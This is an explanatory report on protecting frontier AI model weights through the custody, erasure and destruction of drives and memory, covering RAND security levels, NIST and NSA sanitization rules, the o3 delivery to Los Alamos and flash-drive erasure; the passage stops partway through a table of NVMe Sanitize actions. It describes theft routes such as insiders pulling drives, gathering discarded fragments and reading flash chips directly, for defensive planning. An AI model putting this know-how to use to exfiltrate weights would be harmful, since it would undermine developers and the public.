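# Physical custody, erasure and destruction of hardware that holds frontier AI weights

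## Where copies of the weights sit, and what sanitizing them means

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. The files its developer guards most closely hold its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who copies these files and has enough hardware can run the model. Each copy sits on a physical object, such as a drive, memory module or chip. Someone has custody of that object, meaning they physically control it and must account for it. Eventually the object breaks, goes back to its supplier or becomes obsolete, and someone must then make the weights on it unrecoverable and vouch for the result.

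That person often works for a different organisation from the one that trained the model. The developer trained it, the host runs the machines, and the customer, here a government body, uses the model and may also be the host. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among users, model owners and data centre operators. Users want their data kept private, owners want their weights protected, and operators want protection from whatever code the other two bring in. But only the operator (the host) has the hardware. If a drive goes missing from its building, the developer may have lost control of the model, while the host has lost a drive and perhaps some reputation.

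To use stolen weight files, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, according to a study of how to secure model weights by RAND (2024). RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and said the thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. It compared this with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The figures are old, but the gap between them is enormous. The thief also runs the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall a leaked copy.

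### One copy, from delivery to use

Suppose a developer sends its model to a government data centre that has no internet connection. The files arrive on a transfer drive, which staff connect to a data transfer node, a server that acts as the gateway between outside storage and the data centre's own. The files then go into object storage, which keeps data as labelled units across a large pool of drives. Guo and Tomlinson treat object storage as the backbone of an AI data centre because it stores huge volumes cheaply and survives the failure of individual drives. To survive those failures, it keeps redundant copies or fragments, so a single upload can leave pieces of the model on dozens of drives.

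Servers usually also keep a closer copy on NVMe drives, which are fast flash drives inside the server. When the model starts, the server reads the files into host memory, the memory beside its main processor, and passes them to the accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do the calculation. Each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips in the same package as the processor. The weights have to stay there because, as Guo and Tomlinson explain, the accelerator often has to reload them to produce each token.

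Whether a copy of the weights survives a loss of power depends on the type of memory holding it. The US National Security Agency's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) makes the usual distinction between volatile memory, which loses its content without power, and non-volatile memory, which keeps it. Host memory and HBM are both DRAM, which is volatile. Drives, whether magnetic or flash, are non-volatile.

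The copies on this route are the ones that people made on purpose. Ordinary operation of a data centre produces others.

| Place | What it may hold | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer drive | A whole copy, often the first in the building | Non-volatile |
| Object storage | A whole copy in fragments, with redundancy | Non-volatile |
| Local NVMe drive | A whole copy, or one server's share | Non-volatile |
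| Host memory | Whatever the server is loading | Volatile |
| Accelerator memory (HBM) | One accelerator's share of the running model | Volatile |
| Backups | Everything on the storage system that day, on drives or tape | Non-volatile |
| Swap space | Pieces of host memory that the operating system moved to a drive when memory ran short | Non-volatile |
| Crash dumps | Memory contents that the system wrote to a drive after a failure | Non-volatile |
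| Snapshots | An earlier state of a disk or virtual machine, including files that staff have since deleted | Non-volatile |
| Spare drives | Data that the storage system rebuilt there after another drive failed, or leftovers from earlier use | Non-volatile |

Swap and crash dumps copy data from memory to non-volatile storage, so a server may still hold weights after it has been unplugged and its memory is empty. Operators can switch both features off, but a developer outside the building cannot see whether they have.

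The two types of memory are also hard to tell apart by looking. NSA classes RAM and flash together as solid-state devices, and warns that one kind of RAM, MRAM, keeps its data without power. It advises asking the manufacturer of unfamiliar equipment for a statement of volatility, which lists the product's memories and should identify those that keep data without power. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a draft that NIST has since finalised, also recommends this statement but cautions that vendors word it differently, which makes it risky to compare products.

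RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways to steal weights, because one such copy can undermine the security of an otherwise secure system. It recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems. This is good advice, but when the weights are in someone else's data centre, only the host can follow it.

### A terabyte in eight parts

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), take up 1 TB. They fit on one ordinary NVMe drive, which is small enough for a shirt pocket.

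Now load the same model into a server with eight accelerators that have 141 GB of memory each. Together they have 1,128 GB, so the model fits. Each accelerator holds 125 GB of weights and has 16 GB left over for the working data of the requests it is serving. (At 16 bits per parameter the model would take 2 TB and need two such servers.)

RAND counted the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since a file of several terabytes is harder to copy unnoticed. Size does help against theft over a network, because a large transfer takes time and shows up in the logs, but it helps very little against a person who walks out with a drive.

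A thief who takes the drive has the complete model, unless the files are encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere. If the thief instead manages to recover the contents of one accelerator, they have only an eighth of the model and can't run it, because producing even one token takes a calculation through every layer. They have some complete layers if the host put a block of consecutive layers on each accelerator, but none if it split every layer across the accelerators. Either way, the thief can learn something about the architecture from the fragment, such as the size of the layers and the number format. A skilled team might use it as a head start on training a substitute, though probably not much of one.

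However, someone who collects enough fragments can reassemble the model. If a host runs many identical copies, each split evenly across eight drives, a person collecting discarded, unerased drives at random would need about 22 on average to get all eight parts (8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 21.7). Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Not all of these failures are drives, but at that rate 22 failed drives would not take long to accumulate. A failed drive is therefore a security risk even if it held only a fragment. Failed accelerators pose less of this risk because their memory is volatile, so the share of the weights they held should fade once the power is off.

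### Physical theft and the five security levels

The five security levels also come from the RAND report. Each level, from SL1 to SL5, describes the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. SL1 is enough against amateurs, and SL2 is enough against most professional hackers looking for an easy target. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, and SL5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

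To work out what each level requires, RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Unauthorized physical access is one of the categories, with seven entries:

- direct physical access to sensitive systems
- planting portable devices
- physical access to devices in other locations
- getting past the building's access controls
- defeating the physical protection built into the hardware
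- armed break-in
- military takeover

Most of the list is mundane, although the last two entries sound dramatic. A failed drive at a repair depot seems to fit the third entry, and someone could reach it without breaking in.

RAND's experts largely agreed on how likely ordinary hacking is, but their answers about physical access varied widely, so any ranking of the physical routes is weakly supported. They agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. In a hosted deployment, the relevant insider is a technician with a badge and a legitimate reason to pull a drive, whom the developer neither hired nor vetted.

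RAND's physical measures get stricter with each level. SL2 calls for guarded data centres that admit only authorized people, SL3 for regular sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices, and SL4 for more guards and a meticulous log of all access. At SL5 everyone works under supervision and staff inspect devices routinely. RAND wrote these recommendations for AI companies to apply to themselves, although one of the five settings it considered was on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model. Hosting at a classified government site can help the developer, because the site may already have the guards, vetting and supervised access that a company would struggle to build. RAND called SL5 impossible in 2024 and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

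The end of the hardware's life gets much less attention. RAND's summary tables of measures for the five levels include careful disposal of printed materials at SL2 but have no entry for disposing of drives. SL3 does include NIST SP 800-171, a general standard for sensitive government information. That standard requires organisations to sanitize media before disposal or reuse, but hosts have to look elsewhere for what "sanitize" means.

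### Two meanings of "sanitized"

The US agencies NIST and NSA define sanitization differently. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88, final version, September 2025) defines it as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". NSA defines it as removing information to prevent recovery by "any known technique or analysis".

NIST's version has a blank in it. Whoever owns the data decides how much effort an attacker is likely to make, and picks a method to match. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe three methods in the draft:

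- **Clear** replaces or resets the data in every location that an ordinary user of the device can address, and protects against simple attempts to read it back through the same interface.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, while leaving the device potentially reusable.
- **Destroy** meets the same laboratory standard and leaves a device that can never store data again.

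Clearing, purging and destroying a drive all count as sanitization under SP 800-88, so a host that only clears a drive can truthfully report that it sanitized it, even if a good laboratory could still recover some of its data. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that, for data of moderate confidentiality, an owner may accept the risk that somebody with time, knowledge and skill retrieves part of it.

That risk is unacceptable for weights that a foreign intelligence service wants. In a footnote, Chandramouli and Hibbard tell readers to assume that a party such as a nation-state has the state-of-the-art laboratory, so only purge and destroy in NIST's scheme are adequate against a state. Their draft does say that clearing a drive by overwriting it typically hinders recovery even in a laboratory. However, it adds that flash drives keep spare cells that the user's commands may never reach, and the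 NVMe drives that hold the working copies of the weights are flash drives.

Purge comes close to NSA's definition of sanitization on paper, but a purged drive may still work, and purging often depends on an erase command that the manufacturer wrote and the host has to rely on. Under NSA's definition, sanitization ends with an inoperable device, although NSA makes an exception for DRAM, which users can sanitize by removing the power and which still works afterwards. Reducing a drive to fragments or ash lowers the risk from a faulty erase command, and a witness can check the result more easily.

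Neither definition covers a technique that nobody has invented yet, or one that only the attacker knows. RAND expects capable states to have some such methods, and gives examples of attacks that states developed years or decades before others discovered them. A thief can also keep a drive until a new technique becomes available. The weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but a model that could help with a weapon or a cyberattack could still do so after newer ones exist.

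Which definition of sanitization governs a rack depends on whose rack it is, so the stricter one does not automatically apply where the stakes are higher. NSA wrote its manual for its own staff, components and contractors, while NIST's guidelines do not bind national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. If a host promises to sanitize "in accordance with SP 800-88" without naming a method, the developer does not know whether the host means to stop a curious buyer of second-hand drives or a foreign intelligence service.

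## Who controls access to the racks

A commitment to destroy a drive does little to protect the weights if someone has already stolen the drive. Until it is destroyed, the safety of the weights depends on who can enter the room, open the rack and leave with the drive, which depends mostly on who owns the building.

Government users can get a frontier model in three main ways. An agency can run it on its own machine at its own site. It can rent capacity in a classified region, a group of data centres that a cloud company operates only for secret work. Or it can send its requests to a site that the developer owns or leases. Contracts differ, but the usual division of control looks like this:

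| | Government machine, government site | Cloud company's classified region | Developer's own or leased site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the machine | The government | The cloud company | The developer or its supplier |
| Employs the technicians | The agency or its contractor | The cloud company | The developer, sometimes with a landlord's staff |
| Admits visitors | The site's security office, under government rules | The cloud company, under government rules | The developer's security chief |
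| Can remove a drive | Site staff, under the rules for classified media | The cloud company's staff, under the same rules | The developer's staff, under the developer's rules |

Real arrangements are more complicated than the table shows. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico is a government site, but a private contractor, Triad National Security, manages it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. A developer whose model runs there has the government as its customer but Triad as its host. The company that built the machine may also send engineers for difficult repairs.

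Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle secret information in classified regions. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for comparing security requirements, describes IL6 as a combination of other standards, including FedRAMP High, a strict government baseline for cloud services, and CNSSI 1253, which covers national security systems. A developer can infer from an IL6 authorization that the government has examined the cloud company's controls, but not which of the company's employees replace drives. The developer may be in a weak position to ask, because the cloud company is often its supplier and investor, and sometimes its competitor.

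At a leased site, the developer typically controls its own hall or cage, while the landlord's staff look after the power, cooling and outer doors. These staff have no reason to open a rack, but they have keys to the building.

### The Los Alamos delivery

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. They held the weights of o3, one of the company's reasoning models, for installation on the Venado supercomputer. Vox described the delivery in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026), after its reporter visited the laboratory in January.

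Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that Venado was running o3 on a classified network, for work on subjects such as the aging of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats. The laboratory did not mention briefcases, guards or drives in its announcement. Venado is a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) machine from 2024 with 2,560 NVIDIA chips that each combine a processor and an accelerator. Researchers from all three US nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) share it.

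NNSA (2025) published nearly the same text on the same day, but it referred to OpenAI's "o-series" models where the laboratory named only o3, so OpenAI may have delivered more than one model. Vox also mentions more than one briefcase, though one drive would probably have been enough. OpenAI may have packed spare copies, or split the files so that a thief could not use the contents of a single case. This is guesswork, because OpenAI has not published the size of o3.

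The dates in the two accounts also don't clearly match. Vox reports that Venado moved to a secure network in August, three months after the delivery. The laboratory wrote at the end of August that the machine had moved "earlier this year", which could mean the same month or the previous winter. If Vox's date is right, the weights of a frontier model spent about three months on a machine that was still doing open science. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, so this was hardly reckless. But the armed guards had left by then, and the weights had whatever protection the laboratory gave to an unclassified supercomputer.

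Nothing in these accounts answers the questions that matter most for custody:

- Who kept the transfer drives after the installation, and did anyone return, erase or destroy them?
- Did OpenAI encrypt the files on them, and if so, who held the key?
- Who employed the armed guards?
- Who replaces Venado's failed drives, and where do those drives go?
- Does OpenAI receive any record of this?

The list of organisations involved is uncertain. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI originally planned to deploy the model on Venado with Microsoft, so staff from a fourth organisation may have been in the room with the racks.

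Secrecy could reasonably explain some of these gaps, since a nuclear weapons laboratory has good reasons not to publish how it moves drives. However, the three laboratories have been more open about a model they trained themselves. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, they put their rules for managing data and transferring weights into a single memorandum of understanding before they began to exchange weights. If OpenAI and Los Alamos have an equivalent document, it is not public.

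An armed escort protects weights in briefcases for a day or so, but the copies inside the machine can stay there until it retires. Vox puts the average life of a supercomputer at three to five years, down from five or six. By that estimate, Los Alamos will have to deal with all of Venado's drives between about 2027 and 2029, unless someone replaces or wipes them sooner.

NNSA (2026) announced in July that HPE would build two new supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin hardware. Vox describes one as a machine for weapons research and the other as one for less classified science. If both run the same commercial model, the laboratory may have to handle identical weights under two sets of rules, depending on which machine a drive came from.

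### How a classified facility controls entry

The US intelligence community keeps its most sensitive material in rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out how to build and run them. Venado may not be in a SCIF, because nuclear weapons data comes under the Energy Department's own rules, but people planning secure AI data centres have used ICD 705 as their model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the directive's main requirements while adapting them for AI companies.

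Fences, building passes and controlled corridors well outside the room raise the chance that guards notice an intruder before the intruder reaches its walls. The walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell, with no gaps allowed around pipes and air ducts. The shell must also muffle speech. TEMPEST measures stop equipment from leaking information through radio emissions or the power supply.

Inside, sensors cover the entry points and detect movement. When an alarm goes off, guards have 15 minutes to respond if staff lock the sensitive material in approved containers whenever the room is empty, and five minutes if the material is left out. A hall full of running servers presumably falls under the five-minute rule, because staff can't lock working racks in containers each time they leave.

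People who work in the room need a reason to be there and a security clearance, which the government grants after investigating their background. Anyone else needs an authorized escort. An engineer from the server's manufacturer, for instance, would sign in, leave any phone outside, and work on the machine while a cleared employee watched. A government official from outside the team that runs the room must accredit it before it is used.

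These controls work well against strangers, but much less well against the technician with a badge whom RAND's experts worried about. A drive in a modern server slides out in a few seconds, and pulling one during working hours doesn't set off a motion alarm. Escorts don't help if one of them is the thief. A second person watching, a search at the exit, or a count of the drives would catch this person. An entry log is useful only in combination with the count. The log shows who was in the room on a given day, but unless someone also records serial numbers, nobody will know that a drive left that day.

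### Why the drives stay behind

Commercial weights are normally unclassified. The developer trained them in an ordinary data centre, with staff who mostly have no clearance. Even so, the developer may not be able to get its drives back simply by asking when the host has finished with them.

In US classified computing, staff generally handle a drive at the level of the most sensitive system that has used it, whatever files the drive was supposed to hold. They treat a drive from a top-secret machine as top secret even if the developer stored nothing on it except weights that uncleared engineers work with every day.

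The rule assumes that the system stored everything it could have stored. Swap space and crash dumps can capture a scientist's question about a warhead as easily as they can capture stray weights, and ordinary logs and temporary files can capture the question too. Nobody can rule this out later by listing the files, because the list leaves out deleted data and a flash drive's spare cells.

The same reasoning covers a transfer drive that only carried files in, because the classified machine could write to it while it was plugged in. The usual solution is to make writing impossible, for example with a write-once disc or a device that blocks write commands. Staff can instead plug the drive into an unclassified computer, which sends the files to the classified system through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The drive can then go back to the developer.

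A developer that wants its transfer drives back should find out what the host will plug them into before sending them. At Los Alamos, it is uncertain whether Venado had already moved from an unclassified network to a classified one in May 2025. If it had, the drives probably stayed in New Mexico; otherwise, OpenAI's representative may have flown home with them in the same briefcases.

There is no such workaround for the drives inside the machine. The developer cannot collect them, examine one that failed, or destroy them itself. To watch the host destroy them, it needs an invitation and either cleared staff or an escort. The host's records of the drives may also be classified.

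But the rule also gives the developer substantial protection against theft. A host that cannot return a drive to the developer also cannot return it to the manufacturer for a refund or sell it with the old servers. The drive leaves the site only as classified material or as fragments after destruction under NSA's rules, so a thief cannot get it from a second-hand seller or a repair depot.

The rule exists to protect the government's secrets, and it protects the weights only because they happen to share a drive with those secrets. Weights on a government machine that does only unclassified work get no such protection, however valuable they are.

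The host may want to train the model further. An NNSA programme director told Homeland Security News Wire that the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified data. Models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, so a commercial model trained on weapons data may well be classified itself. The developer would then have no right to see the modified copy of its own product, and every drive holding that copy would be classified, even if it had never held anything else.

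### The SL5 draft standard

AI companies have no directive equivalent to ICD 705. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit started in March 2025, is trying to write one. It is named after RAND's highest security level, which it wants leading AI companies to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029. People from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies contributed to the draft, as did a former NSA cybersecurity director.

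Thiergart and colleagues add requirements for AI sites to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Their version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft. The opponent they have in mind is an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, supported by a state's infrastructure.

The systems that handle the most sensitive weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. The rooms around them, called Red Zones, follow a version of ICD 705. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times (two-person integrity). Everyone else, including vendors and holders of the second-highest clearance, is escorted throughout, and the site logs everything they do.

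The draft calls for interlocking pairs of doors with a small vestibule between them, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. It also calls for sensors that detect this and for more than one proof of identity. The vestibules are at exits as well as entrances, which helps against someone leaving with a drive, but the draft doesn't call for a search there.

At a government site, these rules would treat even the developer's own weight custodians, who hold the company's highest internal clearance, as visitors who need an escort.

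The draft proposes limiting how much data can leave an enclave over the network, so that stealing a large model would take impractically long. Companies sometimes have good reasons to move a large model, so the draft proposes using encrypted physical media for anything too large for the limited connection. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest training one model at several sites and synchronizing it daily by physical media, an idea they call speculative. This would mean hundreds of deliveries a year, each with drives that someone has to carry, log and eventually erase or destroy. The draft specifies only "appropriate physical safeguards" for looking after the drives.

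The draft doesn't cover what happens to those drives afterwards. It uses none of SP 800-53's media protection controls, which include one on sanitization. It includes nine supply-chain controls but omits SR-12, the SP 800-53 control on disposing of components. The word "disposal" appears once, in a NIST passage that lists the stages of a system's life. The task force's own guidance on that passage covers design, manufacturing and integration, but not disposal.

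The June update does not seem to have filled the gap. The web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), is marked as updated on June 4 but is still version 0.1. It has 43 controls in ten families, the same number as in March.

The first version of the standard may omit disposal because it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip design. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete standard on IL6, which brings many ordinary controls with it, so disposal may be added later. The Defense Department's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide* does list disposal among the stages of an AI system's life that it covers.

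Still, disposal also has long lead times, and the first version is supposed to capture the decisions that have to be made early. A company that wants to destroy drives inside the Red Zone needs a room with enough power and ventilation for the destruction equipment, which is much easier to include in the plans than to add to a finished building with a continuous shell. A company that wants to keep every failed accelerator needs to negotiate that with the supplier before it buys them.

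Site approval is another weak point. Under ICD 705, a government official approves the site. The draft gives the job to the company's chief security officer or site security manager, who works for the same chief executive as the people who want the site open. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A government customer will probably want its own inspector, which would be reasonable.

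### RAND's sealed inference sites

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for reaching SL5, at least for models that have finished training. RAND had called SL5 impossible two years earlier. The design is for purpose-built sites that only run a trained model and return its answers. Each site is divided into isolated parts, with one-way diodes to move data between them and mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND says such a site could be built today with proven technology, but it also recommends that interested parties start on detailed designs and prototypes, so the claim has not yet been tested in a real building.

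RAND's summary lists restricted physical access, along with limited connectivity and fixed software, among the operational constraints that make these sites unsuitable for general use. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where customers may accept the inconvenience.

The summary does not mention how hardware leaves the site, and the design makes that question more pressing. Data diodes and proofs protect against weights leaving over a wire, but drives and accelerators still fail, and someone has to go in to deal with them. A host could reduce these visits by installing spare capacity and leaving dead parts in the rack, which would suit a site with fixed software and few visitors. Failed drives would then accumulate until the site closed, when someone would have to account for all of them at once.

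RAND's proposal also fits more than one category in the table at the start of this section, because an agency, a cloud company or a developer could each run such a site. The engineering would protect the weights from many of the people who run the machines, but someone would still control physical access to the site.

### Should the developer keep the keys?

The developer has the most to lose from a missing drive, which is the obvious argument for letting it control the site. It also knows where the weights are, including stray copies that another organisation might not recognize as weights, and it can inspect the hardware without anyone's permission.

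Although the developer has the most to lose from a breach, other people would bear part of the harm. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that draws on 21 experts, argues that private companies probably underinvest in security for this reason. If a foreign state steals a model and uses it for cyberattacks, most of the victims will not be the company's shareholders. The report also points out that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, after concluding that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right about the attacker, but a developer that controls its own site would have to make the same sort of decision about a missing drive, with the same temptation to conclude that the loss was not serious.

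Vetting is the other difficulty, because a private company cannot investigate its staff as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues would have employees fill in a private version of the government's clearance form, and would rescreen the most trusted ones every 13 months. They still doubt this would be enough against the opponent they describe, and suggest that companies may need the government's help.

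Government custody addresses both problems. Staff hold security clearances and face prison if they mishandle secrets, an outside official accredits the site, and drives do not leave intact. But IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. This is a fair warning, but weak evidence about physical access to racks, because the breaches IAPS has in mind seem to be mostly network intrusions. A site with a poor record against hackers can still have an excellent record of stopping people from carrying out drives.

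The better objection to government custody is that the host also has reason to underinvest in protecting the weights, since an agency that loses a developer's weights does not lose the revenue. The agency will guard its own secrets with great care, and the weights will be safe as long as they are kept with those secrets. Venado may have held o3 for months without holding any classified data, and during that time the laboratory had less reason of its own to protect the drives.

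Physical custody also affects who can switch the model off. Vox mentions the feud between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which broke out early in 2026. A developer that falls out with its customer can stop serving the model from its own site, but it cannot enter a classified facility and take the weights back. If the contract requires the customer to delete them, the developer has to trust the customer to do it. Some people see this as an argument for government custody, since an agency may not want a vital system to depend on a company's goodwill, but it is a serious loss of control for the developer.

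A classified government site protects better than the developer's own site against a foreign intelligence service getting hold of a discarded drive. The rule that keeps media at the system's classification level removes most of the routes by which a drive could leave intact, and neither the SL5 draft nor RAND's summary has an equivalent. A classified cloud region should offer much the same protection if the cloud company follows the same rule, though it puts one more organisation between the developer and the rack. The developer's own site is better if the main concern is not knowing what has happened to the drives, because the developer can at least count them there.

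Two-person integrity is more convincing when the two people have different employers, because they are less likely to share a grudge, a boss or a reason to cover up a mistake. A developer could ask that one of its own cleared employees be present whenever the host removes a drive that has held weights. The host would lose little by agreeing, but the developer would need cleared staff near every site and on call at all hours, because drives can fail at any time.

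## Erasing drives under NIST SP 800-88

After staff pull a drive from a rack, it may sit in a cabinet for weeks before anyone destroys it, with its data still on it. Erasing it first usually takes minutes and leaves very little for a thief to recover. Erasure can also leave the drive working, so the host can use it again. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026), a set of webinar slides by the two people who wrote NIST's guidelines and an engineer from the drive maker Kioxia, reports that many organisations are becoming less willing to destroy drives. It describes destruction as the most certain method, but expensive and wasteful.

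The NSA does not accept erasure alone for classified drives, so erasure matters most on unclassified government machines, in ordinary clouds and at the developer's own sites.

### Why deleted weights stay on a flash drive

When someone deletes a file, the operating system usually removes the file's entry from an index and marks the space as free. The contents stay until new data replaces them. On a magnetic hard disk, the host can erase the contents by overwriting them. The disk generally writes new data to the same physical place as the old data with the same address, so a single pass over the whole disk replaces nearly everything. It misses only the areas that the disk has taken out of use because they were failing.

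A flash drive stores data in pages of several kilobytes, grouped into blocks of several megabytes. It can write one page at a time, but only to an empty page, and it can empty a page only by erasing the whole block that contains it. Each block also wears out, often after a few thousand erasures, so the drive delays erasing and spreads erasures evenly across blocks.

The drive keeps an internal map from the addresses the host uses to the pages where the data is stored. Suppose the host writes zeros over address 500, which holds a piece of the weights. The drive writes the zeros to an empty page and changes the map so that address 500 points there. The old page still holds its piece of the weights, but the host can no longer read it because no address points to it.

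When the drive runs short of empty blocks, it picks a block filled mostly with outdated pages, moves the pages still in use to another block, and erases the original. This could happen within seconds, or not for months if the drive is rarely written to. Drives that store weights are rarely written to, because the files change only when a new version of the model arrives.

Flash drives also contain more memory than the host can address. A drive sold as 7.68 TB typically has about 8.8 TB of flash, which leaves 1.1 TB that the host cannot address. The trillion-parameter model from earlier, at 1 TB, would fit in this spare capacity. The drive needs some of the space for its own records and for recovery from chip failures, and a complete copy of the model is unlikely to survive there by chance, but large pieces could.

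Drives also retire blocks that start to fail. The drive copies the data elsewhere and stops using the block. The original data may still be in the retired block, and someone who removes the memory chip and reads it directly may be able to recover some of that data.

Overwriting therefore doesn't purge a flash drive. The seller of KillDisk, an overwriting tool, acknowledges that it meets only NIST's "clear" method on NVMe drives, and that purging them requires the drive's own commands. One of the tool's settings is called "IEEE Std 2883-2022 Clear", after the main technical standard for erasing storage. A developer who saw this name on a certificate might easily overlook the word "Clear" and assume the drive had been purged.

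### Reading the chips directly

In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego measured how much data overwriting leaves behind (*Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives*). They filled drives with distinctive, numbered patterns and tried various ways of erasing them. They then took the drives apart and read the memory chips with their own hardware, which bypassed the drive's map. Any pattern they found was data that the erasure had missed.

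They built the chip reader for less than $1,000, and thought that a simpler version would cost about $200.

Overwriting a whole drive twice usually removed everything, but on one drive about 1% of the data (1 GB) survived twenty passes. Overwriting a single file was much less reliable. All the established methods tested failed, leaving between 4% and 75% of the file's contents on the SATA drives (SATA is an older connection than NVMe). For a 1 TB model, that would be between 40 GB and 750 GB of weights. The percentages came from small files on old drives, so they are a poor guide to how much a host would leave today, but the reason for the failure still applies. A host has the same problem when it deletes one developer's model from a shared drive and keeps the rest of the data.

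Reading the chips of a modern data centre drive would be harder. Most such drives encrypt everything they write, so the old pages contain ciphertext and the thief also needs the key, which is stored in the same drive. If the stolen drive still works and has no password, a thief who finds a way to run their own software on its controller can have the drive decrypt the old pages.

### From device tables to a programme

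The 2014 edition of SP 800-88 had a matrix of approved sanitization mechanisms for each kind of storage, according to Returna's *IEEE 2883 vs NIST 800-88*, a vendor's blog post. A technician could look up "NVMe" and find a command. The final text of Revision 2, which NIST published on September 26, 2025, has no such tables. In it, Chandramouli and Hibbard ask organisations to set up a sanitization programme with a policy, assigned duties, trained staff and records. For techniques, they refer readers to IEEE 2883, NSA's specifications, or another standard that the organisation has approved. Cryptographic erase is the only technique they still cover in detail.

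This makes sense, because a table of commands goes out of date as soon as manufacturers change their drives, and NIST took eleven years to revise the last one. But an organization that promised to follow SP 800-88 could already choose its erasure method, and the third option now lets it choose the technical standard too.

Revision 2 also adds a discussion of how an organisation can establish trust in the vendor's implementation of clearing and purging, since both mostly rely on software inside the drive (its firmware). According to a section-by-section summary of the final text by BitRaser, which sells erasure software, an organisation's policy should cover what assurances it needs from the vendor about the drive's ability to erase itself.

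### How a host chooses the method

Suppose an NVMe drive held the 1 TB model, and the host no longer needs the drive in that server. Under Revision 2, the host first rates the data's sensitivity using FIPS 199, a federal standard that classes information as low, moderate or high according to the harm a leak would do.

The host then considers whether anyone will reuse the drive and whether it will leave the organisation's control. Connolly summarises NIST's advice in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure company Blancco. If the drive stays inside the organisation, purge is suitable at any level of sensitivity. Clear is also an option for less sensitive data, though Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer purge wherever possible. If the drive leaves, purge may be enough for data of low or moderate sensitivity, but NIST advises destroying drives that held highly sensitive data.

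So under the guidelines, a host that rates the weights as high can purge the drive and reuse it in another of its own servers, but can't sell it. If the host rates the weights as moderate, it can sell the drive after purging it.

This makes the rating very important. FIPS 199 is an awkward fit for weights because it concerns harm to individuals and to the organisation's operations and assets. A host that applies it literally might conclude that losing another company's model would do the host only moderate harm. The developer would be wise to specify a "high" rating in the contract.

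"Control" can also cover more than a developer might expect. Under the 2014 edition, a drive sent out for maintenance still counted as under the organisation's control if a contract with the repair company protected its data. A host that still reads the rule this way could send a drive to a manufacturer's depot without treating it as having left the host's control.

After erasing the drive, the host verifies and validates the erasure, two steps that Revision 2 separates more clearly than before. To verify it, staff confirm that the operation finished as it should. To validate it, someone decides whether the weights are really gone, taking into account how sensitive they are. If not, staff repeat the process with another technique or a stronger method. BitRaser lists several reasons an erasure may be inadequate, including inaccessible areas on a drive that seems to work normally, and the use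 of a simple overwrite on a flash drive that has spare capacity.

The final text does not call for elaborate sampling of the drive's contents after a clear or purge, unless the organisation requires it. Sampling a flash drive would reveal little anyway, because the host can sample only the addresses it can reach, and any leftover weights would be elsewhere. The host therefore has to rely mostly on the drive's own report.

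### Purging an NVMe drive

The NVMe Sanitize command erases the whole drive, including its caches and the areas the host can't address. An older command, Format, also has erase options, but on some drives it affects only one namespace (a separately addressed part of the drive), so staff who use Format need to check how much of the drive it erases.

The Sanitize command offers three actions:

| Action | What the drive does | What stays in the flash | Approximate time |
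|---|---|---|---|
| Block erase | Erases the flash blocks electrically | No usable data, except perhaps in blocks that fail to erase | Seconds to minutes |
| Overwrite | Writes a fixed pattern over the memory, from 1 to 16 times | The pattern | About an hour per pass for 7.68 TB at 2 GB a second |
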